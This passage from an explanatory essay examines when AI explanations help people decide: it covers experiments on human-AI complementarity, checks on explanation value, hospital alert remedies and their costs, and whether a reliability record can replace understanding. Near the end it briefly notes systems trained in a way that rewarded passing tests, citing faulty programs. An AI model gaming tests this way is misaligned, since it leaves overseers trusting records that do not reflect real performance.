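Here R is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees what is in the brackets. If V hardly raises the score, either V contains little information about the right answer or the person has already taken it into account.

The researchers tested the idea on 421 people who guessed the prices of 12 houses and then revised their guesses with an AI's help. They made two AI models that were about equally accurate. The first used only four facts that people could easily interpret, such as the year a house was built. The second also used two facts that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so it had information the participants lacked. With the second model, an ordinary feature importance explanation reduced people's errors no more than the prediction alone did (5.9 and 6.0 percentage points). Adding highlights on the features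 where the model had information people lacked brought the reduction to 6.9 points. With the same highlights on the first model, the reduction was only 5.3 points.

The benefit of about one point is small, and the researchers created the gap in people's knowledge themselves, so they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Their analysis of videos suggests that the benefit may be larger in other tasks. An AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information about whether a video was fake. People's judgements carried about 15% on their own and only about 30% with the AI's help, so people left much of the AI's information unused. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the approach to written records by training language models to point out useful signals that decision-makers have overlooked.

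Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this reasoning into a series of checks on explanations themselves. They first prove that an ideal reasoner who can see the whole patient record gains nothing from an explanation computed from that record and the system's prediction. Such an explanation can only repackage what is already there. It helps real people because they don't extract everything from the record unaided. The researchers therefore compare three values:

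| Value | What it measures | What a low result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | How much an ideal decision-maker gains from the details of each case | Explanations have little to improve, so choose another task |
| Human-complementary | How much of that gain people's present decisions miss | People already use most of the information |
| Behavioural | How much people actually improve when they get the explanation | If the other two are high, improve the training or the display |

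An organisation can estimate the first two before it shows anyone an explanation. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, explanations didn't help people judge whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements had missed, so this check would have predicted the failure. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting influential words raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights carry no information about a review, so much of the benefit may have come from people following an AI that was better than they were.

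Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld, who hold that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A note that the system is unreliable for patients on heart drugs wouldn't help Beth verify its answer about her patient, but it could still improve her decision by prompting her to return to her own observations. Guo and colleagues seem right, and their view broadens the search for useful explanations to include facts about the system's track record.

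### When remedies interact

Some remedies reinforce each other. On the ward with 1,000 correct alerts, better understanding alone adds about 58 actions and more power to act alone adds about 202. Together they add about 317, because nurses can then act on the additional alerts they understand. A pilot study of better explanations alone might suggest that they are hardly worth having, even though they would add about twice as many actions if the rules also gave nurses more power to act.

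Other remedies interfere with each other. Cranor warns that frequent, intrusive warnings about minor hazards may teach people to ignore similar warnings about serious ones. If a hospital made its alert for mild dehydration flash red, nurses might notice that alert but start to ignore the one for sepsis. A remedy for disbelief can also make explanations less faithful. Bove and colleagues describe methods that build experts' existing knowledge into explanations, or even change the model, so that the explanations clash less with what experts expect. Nurses might accept such explanations more readily, but they could also miss a fault that only a clash would have revealed.

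Bove and colleagues recommend treating the model, the explanation method and the user as parts of one design, and rechecking the fit whenever one of them changes. On the ward, the hospital should repeat the faithfulness test after a software update. It is usually safest to improve the alerts before making staff more responsive to them, because a rule that makes staff act on every alert will make them act on the wrong ones too.

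### What remedies cost and who should pay

The staff time a remedy takes can reverse a ranking based on benefits alone, so the hospital should compare remedies by the hours of work needed for each additional correct action. Suppose acting on an alert takes 20 minutes of staff time. Training 120 nurses for two hours each, to raise understanding to 90%, takes 240 hours. The extra actions that follow, including those on false alerts, take another 29 hours, bringing the total to nearly five hours for each additional patient correctly treated. A standing order that lets nurses act without waiting for a doctor takes a few meetings to write and leads to about 101 hours of extra work, or half an hour for each additional patient. These invented figures leave out the harm from unnecessary treatment, which the hospital would have to add.

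The hospital must train every new nurse, and perhaps retrain them all after an update, while a developer who removes a common cause of false alarms does the work once for every hospital that uses the system. This is a good reason to ask developers to do more than they often do. Cranor similarly prefers first to take people out of tasks that software does better, then to make the remaining tasks easy, and last to teach people how to do them. She adds that most systems will need some of each.

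Developers are also best placed to describe the limits of their explanations. Bove and colleagues say that even people who build AI systems often don't know the assumptions behind popular explanation methods, and suggest that each method come with a factual description of its assumptions. Without one, a nurse has to work out the limits during a shift, although the designers could have written them down quickly.

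But developers don't decide whether a ward has enough nurses or whether a senior doctor may reprimand someone for waking him, so the hospital has to fix those problems. It's fair to expect nurses to learn what good care requires, as they do with any new equipment, provided the hospital gives them paid time for it. Decision subjects usually didn't choose the system and gain little from the savings it brings, so they have the weakest duty to adapt, and a patient shouldn't have to study risk scores to get pain relief.

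### Can a good record replace understanding?

The easiest remedy for a difficult explanation may be to stop requiring people to understand it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people can trust a model they can't explain as long as it is reliable and its use is justifiable. Their example is paracetamol. People came to trust it, as they did metformin, because of clinical trials and regulators' approval rather than a full account of how it works.

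The argument rests on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. Appeal courts in the United States generally assess whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and don't try to discover what really moved the judge. Babic and colleagues want people to assess AI decisions similarly. They imagine Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A feature importance chart would give him an after-the-fact approximation of the model's calculation, but he couldn't tell from it whether his place was fair. He needs a moral justification based on factors such as each patient's need and the transplant's chance of success, and an assurance that race played no part.

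There are good reasons for this view on the ward. If a good trial found that patients did better when every alert triggered an extra set of observations, it would be hard to defend withholding that care until nurses understood the alert. A proven record is also better evidence than a fluent explanation that may be false. Babic and colleagues also require more than accuracy, since a reliable system that ranked patients by race would fail their test.

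But nobody can tell from an overall record which individual outputs to doubt. In the example of Ana and Beth, the system was right in 60 of 100 disagreements and the nurses in 40. A hospital that went by this record alone would tell the nurses to follow the system every time, and they would be right in 60. Getting another 16 right required knowing that the system did badly with patients on heart drugs. Nurses need to understand where the system fails to make such corrections, but they don't need to know how it works inside.

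A record also describes past cases, so it may stop applying when the hospital updates the software or begins to treat a different kind of patient. A nurse who doesn't know what the system responds to may be slow to suspect this. The record is even weaker evidence if training rewarded the system for passing the tests, as it did with Wen and colleagues' faulty programs.

Babic and colleagues describe a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that reduces the chance of fair treatment for anyone who drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding isn't sufficient for trust, but it also supports keeping some understanding. People who learned about this rule would rightly stop trusting the algorithm, and they would learn about it by understanding the algorithm. A check of overall results could easily miss a rule that affected so few patients. Babic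 and colleagues accept in a note that understanding can be enough to justify distrust, which is a strong reason for somebody to examine how a system works, even if most of its users never do.

A good track record also doesn't help a person whose own case went wrong. The opioid risk score may have been reliable on average, and doctors may have had a defensible policy for using it, but Kathryn's score still counted her pet's medicine. To correct the error, she had to know that the medicine was in her record and that the score used it. Similarly, Tom could receive an excellent justification of the kidney allocation policy and never learn that the hospital had entered his age wrongly.

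Babic and colleagues also concede that institutions can abuse people's trust and may have more credibility than they deserve. A hospital that asks nurses to follow alerts they don't understand should therefore publish how often the alerts are right for different groups of patients, and let someone independent check the figures. A good record could reasonably be enough to justify an extra set of observations. But before an alert leads directly to surgery or a dangerous drug, a clinician should be able to explain from other evidence why this patient needs the treatment.
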